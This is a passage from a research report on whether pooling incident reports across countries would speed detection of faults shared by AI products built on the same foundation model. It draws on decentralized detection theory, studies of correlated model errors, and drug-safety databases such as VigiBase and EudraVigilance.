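| And under-reporting | 0.6 | 237 days | 267 days | 3.4 years |
| And missing model names | 0.3 | 474 days | 504 days | 6.8 years |

The relay lag more than triples the wait when reports are plentiful, but adds only about 6% once all three filters apply. Removing the lag would then shorten the wait by 30 days, while it would fall by 237 days if every report named the model. Pooling reports becomes more valuable in absolute terms, because no single country is likely to collect five usable reports in a reasonable time.

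A filter can improve detection, because it removes background reports as well as reports of the fault. If it keeps a fraction s of the fault's reports and a fraction t of the background, it multiplies the signal by s/√t. A severity threshold that kept a fifth of the fault's reports and only 1% of the background would double the signal. One that kept a tenth of both would cut the pooled signal in the nine-country example from 3 to 0.95. A model that drops exceptions from summaries is probably closer to the second case, because whether an omission injures anyone depends largely on whether somebody notices it in time.

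Real filters are not independent either, because reporting rules that exclude errors like the Irish bank's can remove a whole sector's reports rather than a random share of events.

### Sending summaries instead of reports

Under federated reporting, national authorities could send a central office summaries instead of every file. The theory of decentralised detection studies how much they would lose by doing so. In its standard model, many sensors each observe something and send a short message to a "fusion centre", which decides between hypotheses. Here the sensors would be national authorities, and the hypotheses would be that the AI model has a new fault or that it does not.

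Tsitsiklis reviews the main results in *Decentralized Detection*. If the sensors' observations are independent given which hypothesis is true, an optimal strategy for each sensor is to compute a likelihood ratio and compare it with fixed thresholds. The ratio is how much more probable the sensor's observation is if there is a fault than if there isn't. With only four or five possible messages, the result is sometimes very close to what the centre could achieve with all the raw data. When many such sensors report directly to the centre, the probability of error falls exponentially as their number grows.

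He remarks that the messages most useful to the centre can be very poor when read as local decisions. Two odd reports that justify no action in Lisbon may therefore still be worth passing on, and there is a risk that officials who forward only what looks important locally will hold them back.

Detection also depends on how many times reports are relayed. Tsitsiklis considers a chain in which each sensor receives a yes-or-no message from the one before, combines it with its own observation, and passes on a yes or no. If no single observation can be overwhelmingly convincing, the probability of error never falls below some fixed level, however long the chain. Hierarchies with few layers do much better. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008) note in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* that a hierarchy whose intermediate nodes only relay messages cannot outperform direct reporting from the same sources.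 But they prove that, as sources are added, the chance of missing a real fault can often shrink as fast as it does with direct reporting, even if each intermediate node sends only one bit.

This result is the best theoretical support for federated reporting, since a route from hospitals through 27 authorities to Brussels is a hierarchy with few layers. But it applies only if the number of layers stays bounded, nearly all the nodes are original sources rather than relays, and the system minimises misses while holding false alarms at a fixed level. It also assumes a very large number of sources. In the simplest example Tay and colleagues give, each of two relays collects messages from half the sources and so can make a reliable local decision, which an authority that receives one report a month cannot do.

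Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, tested a more practical form of summary. One of their motivating examples is BioSense, the platform on which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines data from state and local health departments. In their scheme, each site keeps a running score called a CUSUM. The score rises when a new observation fits the suspected change better than normal conditions and falls otherwise, but never below zero. A site sends its score to the centre only when the score exceeds a set level, and the centre adds up the scores it receives.

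In simulations with 100 sites, a low level left about 61% of sites transmitting at any moment in normal conditions, and the centre detected changes almost exactly as fast as when all of them transmitted. With a level so high that only about 1% transmitted, one version of the scheme found a change at a single site in 25.2 steps, compared with 52.1 when the centre added up every score. But it took 4.4 steps instead of 2.0 to find a change affecting all 100 sites, because the high level suppressed weak evidence, and a correlated failure may produce mostly weak evidence. This was still faster than the 8.7 steps the centre needed when it waited for a single site to raise the alarm alone.

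Mei shows in *Information bounds and quickest change detection in decentralized decision systems* that a procedure based on short summaries from sensors can perform as well as the best centralised one, provided the random noise takes a standard form and the signal is strong enough at some of the sensors. A national authority with unusually clear evidence might therefore need to send very little of it.

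All these results assume independence and assume that everyone already knows what to look for, and AI incident reports may not satisfy either assumption. Without independence, simple thresholds may no longer be the best rule, and Tsitsiklis shows that finding the best rule is NP-complete even with two sensors and yes-or-no messages, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. An authority has to know what to look for because it can't compute a likelihood ratio or a CUSUM without a description of what reports would look like if the fault existed. Nobody would have had such a description for "drops exceptions from long documents" before the update. An analyst who thinks of that hypothesis a month later can still reread the original reports, but can't use a month of scores computed for some other fault.

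A gradual rollout creates a milder difficulty because the fault reaches different countries at different times. Xie and Siegmund point out that adding up separate CUSUM scores allows for this, since each site's score can start to rise at a different time. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (2017) also discusses earlier work in which global information gave shorter detection delays than local information alone and let the system control its overall false alarm rate.

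### Turning individual reports into a test

Those methods were designed for measurements that arrive at regular intervals, such as sensor readings. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for reports that people choose to file. The test is meant to detect whether a system, such as a vaccine or a lending algorithm, disproportionately harms some groups of people.

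In this test, the analyst chooses a factor, β, and checks whether a group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users. A group that makes up 10% of a system's users but files 30% of the reports is over-represented by a factor of three. Under-reporting that affects all groups equally delays the result but does not bias it, because each group's share of reports stays the same.

Unequal reporting biases the result, and the analyst has to assume a limit on how much. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average. If a group is then over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, its true rate of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

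An ordinary statistical test would produce too many false alarms if an analyst repeated it after every report. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method that resembles betting. Each group starts with one unit of imaginary money, which the analyst bets on the next report coming from that group. If the group is not over-represented by more than β, the bets lose money or break even on average, so the total is unlikely ever to grow large. The test flags a group when its total reaches 29/0.1 = 290 units, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to at most 10%, however often the analyst checks.

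Dai and colleagues applied the method to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Two other versions of the test needed 34 and 69 reports. They suggest that the method might have found the problem with less data than the original studies used. But the analysis was retrospective and included only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone must already have suspected that condition.

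Splitting the data would have made detection much harder. If those 61 reports had been divided evenly among 12 separate databases, each would have held about five when the pooled test raised its alarm.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used American mortgage data to simulate reports from rejected applicants, divided into 115 groups. When every rejected applicant filed a report, the betting test needed an average of 519 reports at a β of 1.2, but 9,977 at 1.8. The required number depends mainly on the gap between a group's actual share of reports and the share that would trigger the test. For one version of the test, the theoretical limit on the number of reports grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the limit. The number of groups has a much smaller effect. By the same formula, testing 1,000 groups instead of 29 would require only about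 1.6 times as many reports.

The method could be adapted to shared AI failures by grouping reports by foundation model instead of by age or sex. An analyst could then check whether products built on one model account for a larger share of reports than of use. Adding groups has little downside, so the analyst could test many models and versions at once. The analyst would need to know the model behind each report and each model's share of total use, and regulators may not have this information.

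It would also inherit the test's assumptions. The basic version treats reports as independent draws from a fixed distribution, although Dai and colleagues say this can be relaxed. A model update breaks that assumption, and the reports from before the update then delay the alarm because they count as evidence that nothing is wrong. The analyst must also define the groups in advance. If the reporting form records the model's name but not its version, the test cannot single out the version that introduced the fault.

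## Do systems built on the same model fail together?

The calculations above assumed that a faulty update produces reports in many countries at once. That happens only if products built on the same model tend to fail in similar ways. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or very similar ones. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but serve society worse than noisier, independent judgements, because the errors coincide.

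### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate systems agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common, since both are usually right. Suppose the Portuguese and Finnish tools each summarise the same 1,000 documents, and each makes a mistake in 100 of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, both tools will be wrong on about 10 documents and both right on about 810. They agree on 820 documents, or 82%, purely by chance. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

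a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Now suppose both tools are wrong on the same 60 documents. Each is then wrong alone on 40, and they agree on 920. One common measure of error correlation takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

A score of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means the tools are always right or wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their version, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

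### Pairs that share a model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran the most direct test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave AI agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist, and marked the results with ordinary code. In some pairs of agents, both ran the same model from the French company Mistral. In others, one agent instead ran a smaller Mistral model or a model from Google.

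In the main experiment, with 6,000 tasks for each combination, one agent handed its work to the other. When both used the same model, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Some of this overlap may have come from the handoff, because a bad result from one agent makes the next agent's job harder.

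A smaller experiment removed that problem by having agents work on the same task without seeing each other's output. When two agents ran the same model, both failed in 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When one agent ran the Google model instead, both failed in about 64% of such tasks.

Most failures therefore coincided even without a shared model, presumably because some tasks were hard for all the models. The difference of 19 percentage points is a better measure of how much sharing a model adds to the overlap. Switching to another Mistral model reduced the overlap about as much as switching to Google's, so the provider's name alone would poorly predict which products will fail together.

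*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. If three programs fail independently, a majority vote among them should correct many of the errors. Voting achieved only 27% of the improvement that independence would have allowed when all three programs came from one model, and 44% when they came from different models.

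The failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where the gap between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled. This may help detection, since an exemption for carers or a warning about one patient's medicine is also an unusual case.

The main results in both studies come from small or older models doing tasks with a clear right answer. No published study appears to compare finished products that share a base model with similar products that do not. The 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues came fairly close. Their results for shared foundation models were mixed, which suggests that the figures above could be too high for products that deployers have adapted heavily.

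### Models from different providers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions.

An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. For each of 11 datasets, it counted the cases that three competing systems all got wrong. Each chance figure in its rows below is the product of the three systems' error rates.

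| Test | What was counted | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 13% | 42% |
| Toups and colleagues, spoken digits | All three systems wrong | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Toups and colleagues, facial expressions | All three systems wrong | 1.6% | 6.6% |

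On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Some pairs matched for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If such pairs share an undisclosed component, incident reports would not reveal the connection even if they correctly named each product's model.

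Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. They suggest that relying on one model to check another is therefore risky.

For code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with other models, perhaps because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test while giving different wrong outputs. It is therefore unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 share more faults than their predecessors did.

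Researchers also dispute whether the benchmark correlations are real. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may appear related simply because they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, most of the apparent correlations shrank substantially and some became slightly negative.

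Goel and colleagues had tested for this and found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' result does not settle the matter either, because their method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. In a second experiment, they analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no correlation, because the method treated the models' shared mistakes as a sign that the questions were hard. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

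This objection matters less for a fault that arrives with an update. If a tool handled carers' exemptions correctly last week and overlooks them this week, task difficulty cannot explain the change. Leaderboards reveal little about such changes because they test each model at one moment, but Toups and colleagues followed the same commercial systems for three years. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for classifying text as positive or negative became more accurate on one dataset. It corrected 78 cases that it and its two rivals had all got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong. A customer who checked only average accuracy would have seen the improvement but not the new shared failures.

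### Why one fault can look different in each product

Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, but the hospital, the bank and the benefits agency never process the same document. If one model left out exceptions at all three, the result would still be a medical error at the hospital, a wrong statement about fees at the bank and a refused claim at the agency.

The same flaw can make programs fail in different ways, even on the same task. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. On it, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Someone sorting these failures by symptom could have opened 16 separate investigations.

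Fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, also makes shared flaws harder to recognise. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how a general Llama model from Meta and a cybersecurity model with the same architecture judge commands written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. The specialised model kept broadly the same internal route for recognising these commands, but different components had the most influence in the last stages, and it had learned new associations with particular words. An inherited flaw could therefore survive fine-tuning but appear in response to different inputs in each product.

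Changes outside the model can hide a fault or remove it:

- **System prompts.** These are the standing instructions a deployer gives the model. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the style of prompt barely affected which programs failed together, but they tried only three general styles. An instruction to list every exception could prevent the fault in one product and leave it in the others.
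- **Filters and checks.** A hospital tool that compares each summary with the patient's medication list would catch the missing blood thinner. The bank has no equivalent list.
- **Versions.** A deployer that stays on the old version avoids a new fault until it upgrades. Older faults may persist for longer: Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models from successive releases gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong.
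- **Languages.** The evidence here covers programming languages, which had a moderate effect on shared failures. It cannot show whether a model that drops exceptions in Portuguese would also drop them in Finnish.

Because of these differences, people notice the fault in fewer deployments, but pooling reports can still help if it shows up in enough countries. The more serious problem is that the reports may describe such different events that nobody counts them together.

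### How many products share a model

Few public figures show how many products run on each model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the combined reach of the leading models at billions of users but gives no market shares. An older figure is for a vendor rather than a foundation model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a finding that over 60% of the Fortune 100 (a list of the largest US companies) and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen résumés.

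Researchers can trace some of the family relationships between models that anyone can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied about 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and reconstructed family trees that link fine-tuned models to their base models. Such trees could help an investigator find other products at risk, but a model on the site may have thousands of users or none.

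Concentration can make faults easier or harder to detect. If more products use a model, a fault in it will produce more reports. But if nearly all products use it, investigators have few others to compare them with. As with Jo and colleagues' analysis of OpenAI's models alone, they might conclude that summarising benefit rules is simply difficult.

### From errors to harm

Much of the research on monoculture is about outcome homogenisation, where the same person gets the same bad outcome everywhere. The standard case is a job applicant whom every employer rejects. The harm in the running example is different, because a correlated failure across borders usually affects different people, such as the Portuguese patient, who has no dealings with the Finnish benefits agency.

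Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring case with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a language model chosen at random, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and left out the other 75%.

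People were not necessarily worse off overall, though. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, because they were less likely to hire the best candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) also warns against assuming that monoculture is bad just because it is risky in farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop.

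Human decisions can be correlated too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results coincided even more than the models' did. For the darkest skin, however, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected from their error rates, and for the lightest skin, slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

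None of these studies measured how often an error injures somebody or leads to a report, which depends partly on whether anyone catches it first.

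## What drug-safety databases show

AI incident reporting is too new to show whether pooling reports speeds up detection. Drug regulators have pooled reports for more than half a century, and they face a similar problem. Companies sell the same active ingredient in many countries, often under different brand names, and a doctor may see only one patient with a rare reaction to it.

### From thalidomide to VigiBase

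Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors in West Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to the defects in 1961, four years after the launch. In response, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that WHO did so because a rare reaction may only become visible across a very large population.

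Patients, doctors and drug companies usually report to a national body, which sends the reports on to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the WHO. Member countries can search VigiBase themselves, and staff in Uppsala screen it for patterns. By the end of 2025 it held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*).

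Star and colleagues describe one of these screenings, which looked for unknown drug reactions in children. The team excluded any pairing of a drug and a reaction that only one country had reported, because national centres could find those themselves. The remaining data produced 55,108 combinations of drug, reaction and age group. The team manually reviewed 472 of them and selected 27 for closer study. They identified eight signals, three of which later led to changes in product labels.

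Those eight signals show that a pooled database can turn up problems missing from the official product information. Nobody ran the same screening on each country's reports alone, so national centres might have found the same problems. Review capacity was also a bottleneck. The reviewers had a week and aimed for 10 to 15 candidates, because that was roughly what the experts doing the next stage could handle, so they looked at less than 1% of the list.

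### The reporting odds ratio

To decide which reports deserve attention, analysts compare how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. This is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 500 concern drug X:

| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
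| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 98,500 | 99,500 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a/c) / (b/d) = (20/1,000) / (480/98,500) = 4.1.

The odds that a report mentions liver injury are about four times as high for drug X as for other drugs (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.4). The pairing of drug X with liver injury meets both of the usual conditions for flagging, which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) give in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*: the lower end of the interval must be above 1, and there must be at least three or five reports.

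If the same reports were divided equally among ten national databases, each would have two reports of liver injury with drug X, 48 other reports about the drug, 100 reports of liver injury with other drugs and 9,850 reports of other reactions to other drugs. The ratio would still be 4.1, but the lower end of the interval would drop to 0.98 and two reports would be too few, so none of the ten countries would flag the drug.

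Specialists call a flagged pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting", but it is only an alert. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that the signal measures how often people report a reaction, not how often it happens, and that someone has to read the reports before drawing conclusions about cause.

A large advantage of the method for AI regulators is that, unlike Dai and colleagues' test, it needs no figures on how many people use each product. It uses reports about other products as the comparison. A regulator could put products built on one foundation model in the top row and all other AI products in the second, and count omitted exceptions as the reaction. Cutroneo and colleagues note that analysts can apply the method to databases with as few as 500 reports. But if hospitals have to report AI errors and banks do not, a model popular with hospitals will look unusually prone to medical mistakes.

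### What Europe changed in November 2017

EudraVigilance, the European database for suspected drug reactions, provides something close to a before-and-after test of report routing. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run it since 2001. Companies used to send separate reports to national authorities as well as to EudraVigilance. The EMA's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019) explains that since 22 November 2017 they have submitted each report once, to EudraVigilance, which forwards it to the member states. EudraVigilance also took over sending European reports to the WHO.

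Patients and doctors kept their national channels, so Europe has central reporting for companies and federated reporting for everyone else, with all reports ending up in one database. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records 1,526,106 reports from companies about medicines on the market and 239,475 from national authorities, so about 86% came through the central route. EudraVigilance forwarded 287,551 of these reports to national authorities that year, so the authorities still learned about events in their own countries.

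Central reporting looks like a success in the year after the change. The 2017 figures come from the European Medicines Agency's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks from EU Member States* (2019) and *EudraVigilance Medicines Safety Database* (Postigo, Brosch and colleagues, 2018). The European Economic Area in the table is the EU, which still included the UK in those years, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

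| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,471,596 | 2,015,881 |
| Of these, from the European Economic Area | 543,548 | 1,028,386 |
| Signals assessed by EMA's safety committee | 82 | 114 |
| Share of those signals that drew on EudraVigilance data | 63% | 79% |

The committee assessed about 52 signals with EudraVigilance data behind them in 2017 and about 90 in 2018. But on the day the routing rules changed, companies and authorities also had to start submitting non-serious reports, EMA introduced better analysis tools, and companies gained access to far more of the data. Any of these changes could have produced extra signals. The increase also did not last. In 2025, under the same routing rules and with about 1.8 million new reports, the committee assessed only 60 signals.

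To test the route properly, researchers would take one set of reports and work out when each office could first have read them. They would then compare the date the pooled reports crossed the alert threshold with the earliest date any single country's reports did, a comparison that can't be made from annual totals.

### What the non-serious reports added

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) examined one of the simultaneous changes separately, the duty to submit non-serious reports. These made up less than 25% of reports from the European Economic Area before the change and 61.6% afterwards.

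The study ran EMA's usual screening twice, once on serious reports alone and once on all reports. It checked the alerts for medicines with EU-wide authorisation against a list of known reactions. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that the screening flagged, and precision is the share of alerts that matched a known reaction.

Larger databases tend to produce more alerts whatever they contain, so Candore and colleagues built a control set of artificial non-serious reports. They kept each drug and each reaction as frequent as in the real non-serious reports but paired drugs with reactions at random.

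| | Serious reports only | With real non-serious reports | With randomised reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in number of alerts, all medicines | n/a | +5.5% | +4.4% |
| Sensitivity | 10.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Precision | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.5% |

Four-fifths of the increase in alerts could therefore have come from volume alone. The real reports contained some information, because they raised sensitivity slightly without reducing precision. The screening caught 115 more known reactions (4,143 instead of 4,028) and raised 841 more alerts that matched nothing on the list. Two experienced assessors reviewed 40 unmatched alerts, half from each version of the screening, and found none worth pursuing.

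The screening had a sensitivity of only 11%, mainly because 81% of the reactions on the list had never appeared in a EudraVigilance report about the drug in question. It flagged more than half of the reactions that had been reported. No change in the analysis could have detected the unreported ones.

Of about 90,000 alerts for all medicines, 5,981 appeared only when non-serious reports were included, and 1,337 disappeared. The new alerts included many for grave conditions such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. Each drug's reports serve as background for every other drug's, so adding many mild complaints probably made the grave reactions stand out more.

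Both versions of the screening used the same pooled database, so comparing them tests the severity threshold but not the change of route. Candore and colleagues also did not study how long detection took.

It is also a narrow test of the threshold, because EMA's screening raises alerts only for reactions on a list of medically important events. Even many reports of a mild problem would not trigger one. For AI, the result suggests that collecting minor incidents may add little if analysts keep looking only for major harms. It is weaker evidence about faults that mostly cause minor harm, such as a wrong answer about a bank fee, and no evidence about near misses, since these patients did have a reaction.

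The study's breakdown by country is more relevant to federated reporting. Before November 2017, submitting non-serious reports to EudraVigilance was optional, and some countries sent a high proportion of theirs while others sent few. After submission became mandatory, the non-serious share in most countries settled at around 60%. Reports that came only from patients reached EudraVigilance at about four times the previous monthly rate. Some of these may not have been recorded under the old rules, because companies and authorities were also newly required to record what patients told them. Still, the pattern fits the worry that a central office will get a patchy picture if each country chooses what to forward, and it suggests that a clear duty to forward everything can largely fix that.

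### One database, five regions

EMA pools its reports and used to look for alerts in the combined total. Since a revised guideline of December 2016, it has calculated the reporting odds ratio separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. According to Candore and colleagues, an alert requires a lower confidence limit above 1 and at least five reports, or three for drugs under additional monitoring, in any one of the five regions.

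The reason is partly that unrelated reports from other countries dilute local faults, but regional reporting habits can also distort the result. Suppose drug Y is sold only in region A, where dizziness appears in 6 of its 100 reports and in 198 of the 9,900 reports about other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is 3.1, and the drug qualifies for an alert. In region B, patients report dizziness more readily, and it appears in 9,000 of 90,000 reports. If an analyst combines the two regions, the ratio falls to 0.6, and drug Y seems to cause less dizziness than average.

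Drug-safety databases can differ widely in who files the reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that doctors filed 70.5% of the reports in Japan's database, while consumers filed 53.4% of those in FAERS, the main US database for medicines. Patients aged 75 or over accounted for 42.3% of the Japanese reports that gave an age.

Tests of subgroup analysis mostly support EMA's choice. Across five databases with different sizes and contents, analysing subgroups separately worked better than calculating a single adjusted figure. In the large international databases, subgroup analysis improved both sensitivity and precision compared with an undivided analysis. Age and region were the most promising ways to divide the reports there. In the smaller databases, it tended to increase precision but reduce sensitivity somewhat. In a similar comparison using US reports, analysts found 78 signals when they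 divided the reports by age and 58 when they did not.

Size alone is a poor guide to how many alerts a database will produce. Panajotovikj and Mestres calculated the share of drug–reaction pairs in each database that qualified as alerts, leaving out reports on COVID-19 vaccines:

| Database | Reports after removing duplicates | Pairs that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase (global) | 34.0 million | 16.1% |
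| FAERS (US) | 20.2 million | 21.1% |
| JADER (Japan) | 0.9 million | 9.8% |

They suggest that VigiBase ranks below FAERS because it combines countries with different reporting practices, which may dilute the associations. JADER probably ranks last because its reports are spread over almost a million different pairs, so many never reach five reports. These percentages count both true and false alerts, so they can't show which database is most accurate, but they are consistent with the idea that a database can be too small or too mixed.

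EMA stores all reports together and divides them by region during analysis. Europe counts as a single region, so the screening still pools reports from about 30 countries, which limits how far this approach supports national reporting.

### Matching products and removing duplicates

Pooling reports only helps if the database can link those about the same drug. A patient in Lisbon and another in Helsinki may take the same ingredient under different brand names. Neither needs to know this, because EMA keeps a dictionary of medicines that links each product name to its active ingredients, manufacturer and country. Companies have registered more than 1.4 million entries in it. In 2025, EMA matched or corrected 84,358 medicine and ingredient names that people had entered in reports.

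Analysts can then look for problems across related products as well as identical ones. In 2025, for example, EMA's safety committee assessed a signal of skin reactions around tattoos in patients taking any of six related cancer drugs.

An equivalent register for AI would link each product to its foundation model and version. The Portuguese hospital would only have to name its summarising tool, and the register would supply the model and version. This would address the missing model names that added so much time in the earlier calculations. An AI register would be harder to maintain than a medicines register, though, because a vendor can switch a product's model in an afternoon, much faster than a medicine's ingredient can change.

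Duplicates cause the opposite problem, since one event can look like several. A doctor may report a reaction to the national authority while the patient tells the manufacturer, and both reports reach EudraVigilance. With a threshold of five reports, two patients with three reports each could trigger an alert. In 2025 EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and created 106,666 merged reports.

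When Panajotovikj and Mestres removed apparent duplicates, VigiBase shrank from 42.4 to 39.5 million reports and FAERS from 26.3 to 20.3 million. More than half of the reports in FAERS were also in VigiBase, so an analyst who finds a pattern in one database and confirms it in the other may be counting many of the same patients twice.

Their software compares fields such as drug, reaction, timing, age and sex, and treats reports as duplicates if they match exactly or almost exactly. They acknowledge that this can also discard genuine reports. That risk could be greater for AI. If one model makes the same mistake for hundreds of customers in the same week, their reports may look almost identical, and a poorly designed filter would delete the evidence that the mistake was widespread.

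### Where the time goes

National authorities and companies both have 15 days to send a serious report to EudraVigilance and 90 days to send a non-serious one. In 2025, companies met one of these deadlines for 96.9% of reports and the other for 80.4%. National authorities met them for 86.0% and 70.7%.

In the earlier example of a fault spread over 12 countries, relaying reports was worthwhile only when the lag was under 50 days. A lag of 15 days is well under that limit, but 90 days is too long. If authorities took the full 90 days, a fault that caused mainly minor harm could trigger a national alarm before the central office had enough reports.

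Screening adds a further delay after the reports arrive. EMA and the national authorities work from statistical summaries, one for each active substance, which the system generates every month, every three months or every six months. The totals for 2025 imply that about 830 of the 2,799 substances got a summary only twice a year. If the last report needed to reveal a pattern for one of these substances arrived the day after a summary, the pattern might not appear in a summary for almost six months, far longer than it takes to relay a serious report.

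People must then assess the alerts. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, closed 894 without further action and sent 33 (2.7%) to its safety committee.

There is little direct evidence of how much time all this saves. Postigo and colleagues describe a validation study on EudraVigilance data that concluded statistical screening could give significant early warning of drug reactions. But the study measured what this screening added to existing detection methods, so it doesn't show how much pooling reports improves on national databases.

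National authorities do much of the analytical work, even though the database is central. For most medicines with national authorisation, one country is responsible for monitoring the substance on behalf of all the others. The list of substances monitored this way has 1,695 entries. Of the 60 signals that reached the safety committee in 2025, EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27.

The authorities divide the work by substance instead of by territory, and each can read reports from everywhere. This is an alternative to both a single central office and 27 separate ones. In a similar system for AI, one country's authority might monitor a particular foundation model for the whole EU.

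Reports collected in one country can also start the process. In the Netherlands, the drug-safety centre Lareb collects reports from patients and professionals and discusses possible signals with the Dutch medicines regulator. For COVID-19 vaccines, the regulator then forwarded these signals to EMA's safety committee. *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* describes this route for reports of menstrual changes. In 2022, EMA estimated that such reports might account for about 30% of the vaccine reports it had received about women.

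Companies contributed little through one EMA pilot. Between February 2018 and December 2025, it required manufacturers of selected substances to monitor EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signals they found. They sent 61 notifications, of which 13 were valid and only one led to a confirmed signal. They may have raised other problems in their regular safety reports, and the pilot covered only part of the market. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on an AI model's provider to find shared faults just because it is best placed to see them.

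### The vaccine clots of 2021

In early 2021, a few people who had received the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine developed blood clots in unusual places and had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination was strange because low platelets normally make clotting less likely.

National authorities acted first, with several European countries suspending the vaccine from 11 March after reports of clots and a death. Tobaiqy, Elkout and MacLure (2021), in *Analysis of Thrombotic Adverse Reactions of COVID-19 AstraZeneca Vaccine Reported to EudraVigilance*, note that they did so despite assurances from EMA and the WHO that nothing indicated a link. The suspension dates show which authorities were readiest to act, but not necessarily which first noticed the pattern.

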